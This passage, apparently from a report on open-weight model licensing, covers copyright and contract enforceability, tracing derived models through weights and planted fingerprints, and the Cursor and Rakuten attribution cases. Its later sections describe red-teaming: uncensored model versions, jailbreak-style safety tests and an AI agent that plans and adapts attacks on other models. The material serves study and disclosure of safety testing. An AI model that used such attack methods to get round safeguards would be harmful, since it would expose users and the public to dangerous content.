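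If the weights have no copyright, *Jacobsen* doesn't help Tern, because nobody needs a copyright licence from Tern to copy them. The MIT and Apache licences have the same problem, since their notice requirements depend mainly on the threat that anyone who ignores them loses the right to copy.

### Can copyright law cancel the contract?

Tern might rely on the nurse's promise instead of copyright. In the United States, however, federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", state-law claims, including contract claims. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to the exclusive rights of a copyright owner. To decide whether a right is equivalent, most courts ask whether the state claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

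Tern could still face preemption even if it loses on copyright. Courts have often applied section 301 to facts, ideas and other material deliberately left unprotected by copyright. Otherwise, a company could use its standard terms to recreate rights that Congress refused to grant.

The strongest authority on Tern's side is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1996. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with a licence that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The court enforced the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties to it, and many courts have followed him.

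The licence in *ProCD* is a close match for a model licence, since both cover expensive collections of data that may have no copyright. The court upheld it because it did not bind strangers. Easterbrook wrote that someone who found the disc in the street would not be subject to the licence. The farm vet is in much the same position as that finder, so Tern can rely on the case only against the nurse.

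Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced the claim, because Genius was really trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley say the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, has also moved away from *ProCD*. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Tern is based, so Tern cannot be confident of winning there.

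A Californian trial judge, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* in 2024. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. X sued for breach of its terms, though its users owned the posts. Alsup applied a different form of preemption, under which a state-law claim fails if it would obstruct the purposes of federal law. He found that X was claiming a right to exclude others that its users had never given it, that its terms would leave no room for fair use (copying that the law permits without permission), and that it was restricting material Congress had left open. He contrasted an individually negotiated contract with X's "massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that users can only take or leave. A popular model's licence looks more like X's terms.

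Henderson and Lemley expect different terms to fare differently.

| Term | Why copyright law might displace it | Why it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the model to build a competitor | It restricts copying and learning from unprotected material, and blocks competition | Courts that follow *ProCD* generally enforce two-party contracts |
| Non-commercial use only | It controls who may copy unprotected material | It resembles a demand for payment, and *ProCD* upheld a similar limit |
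| Naming rules and limits on derivatives | They deal directly with copies and modified versions | The *ProCD* rule |
| No impersonation, malicious code or deception | Alsup's objection to private regimes could extend to it | It protects privacy or safety and has little to do with copying |

Bans on harmful use are therefore most likely to be enforceable as contract terms, and they may be the hardest terms to enforce through copyright. This is a problem for a developer concerned about safety, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Tern could have a valid promise from the nurse not to use the model for fraud and still have no claim when the vet's neighbour uses it that way.

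### Terms that go too far

In American courts, a developer can also lose the right to enforce terms by using its copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover. The defence, called copyright misuse, comes mainly from *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), in which a software licence barred the customer from developing competing products for 99 years. In a later case, Alcatel lost its claim because it licensed its telephone software only for use with its own equipment.

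Misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, so it matters only if Tern has a copyright. In a contract case, the nurse could instead argue that a ban on competing models violates competition law or public policy. Henderson and Lemley observe that courts give companies wide freedom to choose their customers but are more suspicious when a company will deal only with people who promise not to compete.

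This argument is still hard to win. When the data company hiQ accused LinkedIn of anticompetitive conduct for blocking its data collection, the trial court found the antitrust claims implausible. A small developer like Tern would also rarely have enough market power to worry a competition authority. The argument doesn't seriously threaten a term that forbids weapons development or fraud, because such a term doesn't protect the developer from rivals.

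### Rights that do not depend on copyright

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade-secret law can apply to some people who never agreed to the terms, because a person may be liable for taking a secret from someone they know, or should know, is breaching a duty of confidence. But Tern gives its weights to anyone who clicks, so it would struggle to show that they are secret. Henderson and Lemley add that a trade-secret claim over widely shared material depends on an enforceable promise of secrecy, and that US law lets people study a product they obtained lawfully to work out how it was made. Meta had a more plausible claim over the first LLaMA weights, which it sent only to approved applicants, though that claim would have weakened quickly once the torrent spread.

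The EU's 1996 database directive creates a right that American law lacks. A database maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. The right applies even to people who never agreed to any terms, so in principle it could cover the vet in Spain. There are three difficulties. First, the directive covers collections of independent items that people can access individually, whereas a single weight means nothing without the others. Second, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that investment in creating data doesn't count, and training creates the weights. Third, the right generally belongs to makers based in the EU, so it would not help a Californian company, and a French developer would still face the first two difficulties.

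Unfair competition law has already protected a model in China. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister service, which had accused a rival, Yiruike, of copying the model behind an AI filter that turns people into cartoon characters. The court treated the model's structure and parameters (its weights) as a competitive interest that the law protects. This helps developers because they don't have to prove copyright in the weights. But a claim depends on unfair conduct in the market, so it suits a case against a rival company much better than one against a volunteer or a vet. Douyin also hadn't invited the public to download its model.

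In the United States, Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to displace most unfair competition claims based on copying. They also see little hope in the anti-hacking statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break that statute merely by using the access for a forbidden purpose, and the nurse had lawful access to Tern's page. A separate law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but someone who downloads openly available weights has no lock to break. The Copyright Office has also taken the view that getting around a model's safety training is not the kind of lock-breaking this law forbids.

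### Other people's works inside the weights

Whether Tern owns its weights is a separate question from whether the weights contain copies of other people's works. Recent European cases on AI and copyright mostly concern the second question. If Tern-8B had memorised a novel, the novelist might have a claim against everyone who copied the model, including the vet. Tern's licence would be no defence, because Tern can't give permission to copy someone else's book. Even if the novelist won, Tern would not gain any copyright in the rest of the weights.

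The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image model that people could download. Getty argued that Stability was liable for importing an infringing copy because it had trained the model on Getty's photographs. In 2025 the High Court accepted that an electronic file can be an "article". But it found that Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's works, and held that a model is not an infringing copy merely because it was trained on such copies, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

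The court did not decide whether the training itself was lawful. Getty had pursued other claims until closing submissions, then abandoned them. In her later ruling on the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge wanted this recorded so that nobody could suggest she had decided them. She also gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Getty was due to argue that appeal in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

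A Munich court reached a different result in November 2025, in a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the memorised text inside a model was a copy under copyright law. The judgment was not final when issued and was open to appeal.

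The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they involved different laws and different facts. The English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of Getty's photographs, while the Munich court had evidence that the model output particular lyrics. A model could contain a few memorised works and no trace of most others. The Munich approach is more worrying for the vet, because a song or book in the weights could remain a problem however many people had passed the file along. Tern would have little to gain from raising the issue, because a developer that claimed ownership by arguing that its model was full of stored works would be helping the people who want to sue it over its training data.

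### Why developers may hesitate to sue

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley wrote that they knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, although users had breached such terms. Licences for Stable Diffusion prohibited harassment, for example, but people were using versions of the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that did this, but the model's developers did not sue them.

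Cost is an obvious explanation, though some of these companies could easily afford the lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suggest another. Many developers train their models on material from websites whose terms forbid it, and argue in their defence that such terms should not restrict them. If a developer sued over its own terms, opponents could quote its arguments against it in the next case about training data. It would also risk a ruling that weakened every model licence.

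They think courts could enforce some terms, especially narrow bans on specific harms, when the user really agreed to them and the court follows *ProCD*. A company that clicked through a gate and then sold a service for impersonating people would be a much better test case for enforcing them than a nurse who emailed a file to a friend.

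## How is a breach found, and who can be made to comply?

Even with a good legal claim, a developer can enforce its terms only if it notices that somebody is using the model, shows that the model descends from its own, finds out who the user is, and has a remedy that the user would care about. If Tern had an even chance at each of these four steps after passing the ones before, it would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

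### What Tern could do about the farm vet

The farm vet in Spain runs the compressed copy of Tern-Vet offline and charges farmers for reports written with it. Suppose Tern's terms forbid this and also bind the vet, which is the assumption most favorable to Tern.

Tern will probably never hear about the reports. The laptop sends Tern no data, and the farmers see only the finished text, which could have come from many other models or from the vet.

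If a farmer did mention the software to someone at Tern, Tern would have to show what was on the laptop. It couldn't open the file or query the model without the vet's cooperation or a court order, and a court would want some evidence first.

Identifying the vet would be easy, because the vet signs the reports. If Tern suspected an anonymous forum account, identifying its owner would be much harder. Tern would have to persuade the forum to release the account's records, or a court to order their release, and the records might contain only an email address.

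The remedy is also weak, because a lawsuit in Spain would cost Tern far more than any fee it lost, and Tern could not check that the vet had deleted every copy. Tern would have even less leverage over someone who uses the model for private amusement and, unlike the vet, has no income from it and no customers to lose.

Republishing is easier to notice than private use, because anyone can download the republished file and examine it.

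### Comparing the weights

The most direct way to test whether one model was derived from another is to compare their weights. Models trained separately normally have very different weights, even if they share the same design, because training usually starts from random values. A modified model starts from its parent's weights and tends to stay close to them.

The Hugging Face account DreamFast has published two comparisons of this kind, using the open-source toolkit Abliterlitics. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* covers 23 modified versions of a small Google model, most of them uncensored, chosen because they were popular or recent. The model's weights are divided into 719 blocks called tensors. The lightest modification changed 21 of them and the heaviest 381, so every version still shared at least 47% of its tensors with Google's original.

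Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers 12 versions of a larger model. One of them changed 620 of 666 tensors, but by less than 1% on average, so anyone with both files could trace that version to its base model. This was a fairly easy test because the modifiers weren't hiding their base model and most had made small edits. Months of further training would change the weights much more.

All versions of Gemma are related, so shared descent does not prove that one was copied from another. To check for copying, an investigator subtracts the base model's weights from each version and compares the edits that remain. A common measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| × |b|), where a and b are the two edits written as lists of numbers, a·b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their overall sizes. Edits that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated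 edits score about 0.

In the comparison of 23 versions, the accounts infinimind and TrevorJS had published bit-for-bit identical weights, and infinimind credits TrevorJS. Models from bendernina and PhysShell had a similarity of 0.99999 across 345 changed tensors, but neither account credits the other. The similarity score cannot show which model came first or whether both accounts took theirs from somebody else, though upload dates might help.

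Abliterlitics lists two more groups as identical, but the models in each group match only in which tensors were changed. In one group, four fine-tuned models have changes in the same 294 tensors, but the resulting values differ. In the other, two models have changes in the same 381 tensors, but the changes are 7.5 times as large on average in one model as in the other. People who use similar training software will often change the same tensors, so this kind of match is weak evidence of copying.

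The comparison found no copies among the larger model's ten full modifications. The similarity between every pair of edits was close to zero, although all ten modifiers were trying to do much the same job on the same base. The method can therefore distinguish copying from independent work, at least when the copy is largely unchanged.

That result also suggests what merging would do. If someone averages two versions of Tern-8B whose edits are unrelated and equally large, the similarity between the merged model's edit and either parent's edit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Both parents would still be easy to recognise. Real merges may weight the parents unequally, which would make the smaller contributor harder to recognise.

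Rounding is more likely to erase small edits. Two of the 12 versions of the larger model are adapters, which their publisher also offered already combined with the base model. The edits averaged 0.05% and 0.09% of the size of the weights they changed, but the 16-bit format of the combined files can only record changes of about 0.8% or more. Most of the individual changes were lost when the publisher saved the files, and the combined models behaved almost like Google's original. Abliterlitics could still find a faint trace of the intended pattern by looking at many weights together.

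Evidence that a model descends from the base model should easily survive this sort of rounding, since each weight stays close to its old value. Evidence of who made a particular small edit is more easily lost. If the volunteer compresses Tern-Vet to 4 bits per weight, Tern could probably still recognise Tern-8B in the result, but the nurse might struggle to prove that it came from Tern-Vet and not from some other light modification of Tern-8B.

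### Comparing behaviour

Investigators can usually use a hosted model but not open its files, so they have to compare its behavior with that of the licensed model.

The two Gemma comparisons include a measure of this called KL divergence. For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If P(x) is the base model's probability for token x and Q(x) is the modified model's, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Abliterlitics measured it for the first token of the reply to each of 100 harmless prompts. The 23 versions of the smaller model scored between 0.001 and 1.10, and 18 scored below 0.1.

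Low scores are consistent with descent, but the tests included no unrelated models, so they don't show how low a score must be to count as evidence. To find out, Tern would have to run the same prompts on many models it knew to be unrelated. Many hosted services also return only text, without the probabilities needed to calculate the score.

An investigator shouldn't expect a true copy to match the original's test results exactly, because even identical weights can produce slightly different results. The TrevorJS and infinimind models have the same weights, but given the same 400 harmful requests, the first complied with 397 and the second with 394, according to an AI judge. On a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 88.3% and 87.9%. These gaps must come from something other than the weights, such as the settings files supplied with each model or small numerical differences between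 runs.

Published scores are an even worse basis for comparison. One modifier reported a divergence of 0.0006 for its model, but Abliterlitics measured 0.0536 for the same model, about 89 times as much, apparently because they calculated it differently. Tern would need to test both models itself, using the same method.

A behavioural match could also come from distillation, which copies a model's replies but not its weights. Tern might object to that too, but on different grounds and possibly under a different term of the licence.

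### Planting a fingerprint

A fingerprint is a measurable trait that shows one model descends from another. The traits described so far occur naturally, but a developer can also plant one. Before release, the developer trains the model to give unusual but harmless replies to a few secret prompts that ordinary users would be very unlikely to type. If a suspect model gives the planted replies, it probably descends from the developer's model.

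Suppose Tern plants replies to 20 prompts and counts five or more matches as a positive result. An unrelated model matches any one reply 1% of the time by chance. If p is the probability of a match on each prompt, the chance of at least five matches is the sum, for k from 5 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 prompts. For the unrelated model, p is 0.01 and the chance is about 1.4 in a million.

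For a real descendant, the answer depends on how many planted replies survive modification. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Tern planted 100 replies and required nine matches.

| Chance of a match on each prompt | At least 5 of 20 | At least 9 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated model) | 1.4 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| 10% | 4% | 68% |
| 25% | 59% | over 99.9% |
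| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With 20 prompts, Tern would almost always recognise a descendant that kept half of the planted replies, but would nearly always miss one that kept a tenth. Planting more replies would make a descendant that kept only a tenth much easier to recognise. But Tern would have more to train into the model, and one of the odd replies would be more likely to turn up in ordinary use.

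Lowering the threshold is less attractive. If Tern required only four matches out of 20, it would catch 13% of the descendants that kept a tenth of the replies, but false alarms would rise to about 43 in a million. If Tern tested two million unrelated models, roughly the number on Hugging Face, it would get about three false alarms with the five-match rule and about 85 with the four-match rule. Tern should treat a positive result as a reason to look more closely, ideally at the weights.

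All these figures assume that the matches are independent, which is doubtful because a modification that destroys one planted reply may well destroy similar ones. In an extreme case, half of all modifications would leave every planted reply intact and the other half would destroy all of them. Average survival would still be 50%, but Tern would detect only half of the descendants instead of 99%. False alarms can also cluster. If one unrelated model in a hundred gave all 20 replies, perhaps because its developer had trained it on text that contained them, each prompt would still have a 1% match rate, but the false alarm rate would be 1% instead of 1.4 in a million.

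The survival rates are assumptions too. Tern could estimate them before release by fine-tuning, merging and compressing its own copies and counting the replies that survived, but it couldn't anticipate everything outsiders might do later. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed methods for tracing a model's origin among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

If Tern uses a fingerprint as evidence, it might have to reveal some of the prompts to convince a host or a court. It could no longer rely on those prompts staying secret, so it would make sense to keep a few others in reserve.

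### Marking each copy

If Tern gave each approved recipient a copy with a different fingerprint, it would have to check any leaked file against all of them, which multiplies the risk of a false match. With 1,000 recipients and a false match rate of 1.4 in a million for each, the chance of wrongly matching at least one innocent person is about 0.14%. A match would be enough to start an inquiry, but a poor reason to accuse anyone without other evidence.

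The rounded adapters suggest that such a mark, if made of very small changes to the weights, could mostly disappear when somebody saves the model in a coarser format, even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

None of these methods affects a model while it runs, so a model on a stranger's computer will keep working even if Tern proves that it descends from Tern-8B. To prove a breach, Tern would also have to show which licence term the publisher broke, because most open-weight licences allow people to publish modified versions.

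### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In two cases from March 2026, outside developers found evidence of a model's origin in a label that the company had left visible, so they didn't need a fingerprint.

Cursor, an American company, makes a popular AI coding program. When it launched its Composer 2 model, it presented it as its own work and did not mention Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Fynn passed Cursor's internet traffic through a monitoring program and read the model's internal name in one of the requests. *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives that name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

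Kimi K2.5's licence adds one condition to the MIT licence. Commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative must prominently display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A user quoted this condition in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, so it very probably exceeded the revenue threshold.

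Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). That is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor had merely renamed another company's model, but the naming rule covers derivatives however much work has gone into them.

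Cursor then documented the base model openly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. Training on this scale would be much harder for a planted fingerprint to survive than the light edits in most of the Gemma versions. Fynn's method avoided this problem because it relied on the name in the request, which did not depend on how the weights had changed.

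Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and said it was pleased that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation for its model. Huxiu adds that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through an authorised arrangement with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses. If that arrangement had its own terms, Cursor may never have had to give the prominent display that the public licence requires. Disclosure in a technical report would probably not satisfy that requirement, since few customers read one. Cursor kept the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, in May, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

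### Rakuten and DeepSeek V3

Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said a government programme had paid part of the training cost. The company credited "the best from the open source community" without naming any model.

Within a day, developers had opened the configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0, which tells other software how to load the weights, and found the model type "deepseek_v3". The number of layers and other dimensions also matched DeepSeek V3, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). King of Computer Media and Huxiu report that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and supplied its own Apache 2.0 licence. After criticism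 spread, Rakuten added a file named NOTICE that acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright.

The configuration file is only weak evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights. It shows that the two models share a design, but a company can use a published design to train new weights from scratch. Huxiu notes that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has said that part of the design of its Inkling model came from DeepSeek V3. The NOTICE file is better evidence, since Rakuten would have had little reason to acknowledge DeepSeek's copyright if it had used only the design. Comparing the weights could settle the matter, because both companies have published theirs.

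Rakuten's obligations to DeepSeek depend on which version of the model it used. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released an updated V3 under the MIT licence in March 2025. That licence would have let Rakuten release its own changes under Apache 2.0, as long as it kept DeepSeek's copyright notice and the licence text. Removing the licence file broke that condition. A NOTICE file that acknowledges DeepSeek's copyright corrects part of the omission, and adding the MIT text to that file would correct the rest.

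The first V3 weights, from December 2024, had a stricter licence. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, on the Open Source Initiative's forum, explains that DeepSeek applied the MIT licence to the code and a separate agreement to the model. That agreement, reproduced in AboutCode's licence database, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same use restrictions on recipients as an enforceable term. Apache 2.0 contains no such restrictions, so if Rakuten started from the December 2024 weights, crediting DeepSeek would not have been enough. The missing MIT file doesn't show which version Rakuten used, because the code for both had an MIT licence.

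Rakuten's correction was also rather limited. King of Computer Media reported that the company had made no public statement. The model's Hugging Face page (Rakuten, 2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0 and the developer as Rakuten, and its description doesn't mention DeepSeek. A reader would have to look through the model's files to find the name. A Japanese AI researcher quoted by King of Computer Media pointed out that Rakuten had been more open about an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B, which it said it had developed from Mistral-7B.

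### Do terms mainly constrain visible companies?

The two cases partly support the view that licence terms chiefly constrain companies with assets, customers and reputations. Both companies gave credit soon after outsiders exposed the omission, apparently without needing a lawsuit. The four requirements for enforcement were easy to meet because the products were public, the labels pointed to the base model, the companies were known, and both had reasons to care about the criticism. Cursor wanted customers to regard it as a serious AI developer, and Rakuten had taken public money for a model that it promoted as a national achievement.

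A later case followed the same pattern. In September 2026 the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN introduced HUMAIN M3, which it first promoted as "100% Saudi", according to Huxiu. Readers noticed that its name and size matched those of M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the person who had posted the claim then acknowledged the connection. HUMAIN (2026) described the model as "Developed by MiniMax" in the title of its 3 September press release.

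Being visible made these companies easier to correct, but it did not make any of them give clear credit at the start. Strangers could detect the lack of clear credit because the companies had left revealing names or numbers in public. A company that removed such traces and offered only hosted access would be much harder to catch, and nobody can count how many have done so successfully.

It is also hard to tell how much of the pressure to comply comes from the licences and how much from embarrassment. Critics would probably have complained about a "Japanese" model built on DeepSeek even if the licence had required no notice. Because it did require one, they could point to a specific fault, which Rakuten could easily fix.

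The terms at issue also required only adding a name or a text file, which costs a company almost nothing, so even mild pressure can be enough to make it comply. A ban on commercial use would have threatened Cursor's whole product and given it much more reason to conceal the base model or fight the claim in court. The incentive to resist Z.AI's security review for large companies that host GLM-5.3 falls between these two cases, because a company that fails the review could lose a line of business.

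The developer must also want a remedy. Huxiu argues that Chinese developers have often given up licence fees in return for wide adoption, and have even helped customers present the resulting models as sources of national pride. Moonshot gained publicity from Cursor's admission and had little reason to punish a company that was showing how useful Kimi K2.5 could be. A developer trying to prevent harmful use would have different priorities, and would more often be dealing with people who have no public product to protect.

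Some of those people follow the rules anyway. For example, infinimind credited TrevorJS for a set of identical weights, although TrevorJS could probably have done little about an uncredited copy. Hobbyists care about their standing with one another, and a clear request for credit may be enough for many of them. Such a request will do much less to restrain someone who wants to use a model for fraud and never intends to publish anything.

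## Can an agreement keep safety results confidential?

An agreement can stop its signers from revealing how a model behaved in a safety test, but anyone else who has the weights can still test the model themselves. How long a result stays secret therefore depends mostly on who has the weights and how hard the test is to repeat.

### Four arrangements

**Confidentiality agreements with testers.** Developers often let outsiders test a model before or after release if they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI pays people to find ways around the biological-safety protections on its hosted models. The terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) are broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." That sentence sets no end date. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and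 kept the NDA.

OpenAI gives some outside assessors more freedom, supporting them in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". An organisation that examined the risk testing of gpt-oss went through such a review. It kept its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential. No seller of modified models seems to have published its own tester agreement.

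**Results for buyers or approved users only.** A seller could keep a test report behind the same gate as the model, or send it to customers who sign an NDA. Cloud companies commonly share their security audits this way. There seems to be no public example of a seller doing this for a modified open-weight model.

Since the 1980s, database companies have used licence terms that forbid publishing tests or criticism. Programmers call them DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose speed tests made Oracle's database look slow. AIxFun eStudio, which sells modified models, has a related term that forbids disparagement.

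**Temporary embargoes.** Security researchers often report a flaw privately to a software project and publish the details later. Z.AI and Anthropic do this with flaws that their models find.

### AIxFun's ban on disparagement

AIxFun eStudio forbids licensees from publishing "defamatory or disparaging statements" about the company, its founder or its models. Defamation is roughly a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the law already provides a remedy for it. "Disparaging" is broader because a true statement can disparage a product, and the licence doesn't define the word.

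The clause doesn't forbid testing or publishing favorable results. Suppose a buyer finds that a portrait model produces sexual images in response to 30 out of 100 innocent requests, and publishes the figure. AIxFun could call that disparaging, although some customers might want a model that does this. A careful buyer can't tell in advance which results are allowed, and may publish only the favorable ones.

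If AIxFun ended the licence over a bad review, a reviewer who deleted the model as required could not rerun the test to answer objections. AIxFun risks little by including the clause, because if a court refuses to enforce it, another term keeps the rest of the licence in force. The licence also lets AIxFun choose between American and Israeli courts, which could discourage a hobbyist from arguing.

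### A withheld test that an outsider repeats

Suppose a fictional seller modifies Tern-8B to write crime stories and sells the result for $15 as Tern-Noir. Before the launch, two testers send 500 harmful requests to both models. Tern-8B refuses 450 of them (90%) and Tern-Noir refuses 60 (12%). The testers have signed NDAs, the licence forbids buyers to publish tests, and the seller advertises Tern-Noir as "safety tested" without giving its refusal rate.

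One buyer breaks the licence and posts the file on another site, where an outsider finds it. The outsider doesn't have the seller's 500 requests, so they take 200 from a public collection. Tern-Noir refuses 26 of them, or 13%. The standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share refused and n is the number of requests. That is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 200), or about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 8% to 18%. The refusal rate on a different collection might fall outside that range, but it is very unlikely to be close to 90%. The outsider can check by sending the same 200 requests to Tern-8B.

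A laptop that produces 15 tokens a second would take a little over half an hour to write 200 replies of 150 tokens each. Grading them would take longer but would need no special equipment.

The seller may have a good claim against the buyer who posted the file, if it can identify that buyer. The testers kept their promises. The seller has no contract claim against the outsider for publishing the 13%, because the outsider never promised to keep it confidential. The seller's own test report might be a trade secret, but US law lets others discover the same fact independently. If the outsider knew that the copy came from a breach, the seller would have a better argument about the file, but the 13% would still be hard to make confidential again.

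With hosted access, the seller could close an outside tester's account or change the model before anyone checked the result. Even so, a company whose model is widely available can't choose who tests it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, tested GLM-5.3 and published the results.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

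In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the results of a pilot for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which measures how often models help with terrorism-related requests. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, ranging from 7 billion weights to companies' largest products. Two were uncensored models that third parties had made and posted on mainstream repositories, so the organisation could presumably test them without asking their makers.

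Tech Against Terrorism had listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism, and the pilot tested 26 of them. The requests were all in text, and stated a harmful purpose, a benign one or none. Each model got one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up after a refusal. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses.

Across all models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model gave a warning and then supplied the content. Around a third of responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

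The average model received about 92 requests. If the two uncensored models received that many, the 89% figure has a margin of error of about six points, and a score of 100% is consistent with a true rate of about 97%. The difference between the two models may be real, but both figures are far above the average. Two models are too few to represent uncensored models in general, and the organisation included them as a worst case. The pilot also did not test persistence, so a determined user might get more out of the ordinary models than these results suggest.

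A modifier who had privately measured the same thing would have gained little from keeping it secret after July.

### What stays secret longer

**Training data** is harder to discover than a model's behaviour. If the nurse in Leeds publishes Tern-Vet but not the case notes, a tester can measure how well the model answers questions about sick cows, but can't reconstruct the notes. Models sometimes repeat passages they have memorised, as OpenAI's did with German song lyrics, so withholding the notes doesn't guarantee they stay secret.

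**Internal methods** also tend to stay confidential, because many different training procedures could have produced similar weights. Outsiders can't test versions that the developer never released. If Tern trained six versions of Tern-8B and published the safest, an NDA could keep the other five versions' results private for as long as the staff and testers stayed quiet.

**Expensive tests** fall in between. A test of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs participants, supervision and specialists to judge the results. Few people could repeat it, and those who could may want the developer's cooperation for other work. OpenAI's $50,000 reward suggests that the skills needed to defeat a well-protected model are still worth paying for.

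AI is making some of that expertise easier to get. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an AI agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 planned attacks on four models, carried them out and changed its approach when they failed. Work like this once needed an experienced human tester, so developers may not be able to rely for long on a test's difficulty to keep its results confidential.

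### The case for secrecy, and the ways it misleads

The best reason for confidentiality is that a report explaining exactly how a tester got dangerous information from a model can help others do the same. This reason applies to the prompts and the harmful replies, but rarely to the overall refusal rate. A developer can publish the rate, the number of requests, the version tested and the general method, and withhold the rest.

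Secrecy can also give a developer time to fix a fault. This works for any model before release. After release, it works well for a hosted model but much less well for open weights, because people who already have the faulty version keep using it without a warning.

Developers may also test more candidly if they don't expect every bad result to be publicized, and a company that has to publish everything might run fewer tests. These concerns are plausible, but they support giving testers a private period before publication more than they support permanent confidentiality.

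Keeping safety results confidential harms the people who rely on them. Tern-Noir's buyers know that the seller tested the model but not how it performed, and someone who plans to use it in an app for teenagers needs to know. A regulator that sees only the advertisement would be misled in the same way.

Selective publication can mislead people even when every number is accurate. Ubicloud paid a company called Superagent to test four models through hosted services. Superagent ran well-known public tests and also had an AI agent try new attacks and look for failures in the models' written reasoning. Each method produced a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

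| Model | Public tests | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 |

A seller of Kimi K2.6 could truthfully say that the model scored within 1.2 points of Claude on public tests, but under adaptive attack the gap was almost 32 points. The adaptive results are rough, since the agent made only 12 to 15 attempts in each of five categories and would choose different ones if it ran again. Ubicloud warns readers to treat them as a direction and not a precise ranking. The large gaps are still difficult to dismiss, and a buyer who saw only the public test results would not know about them.

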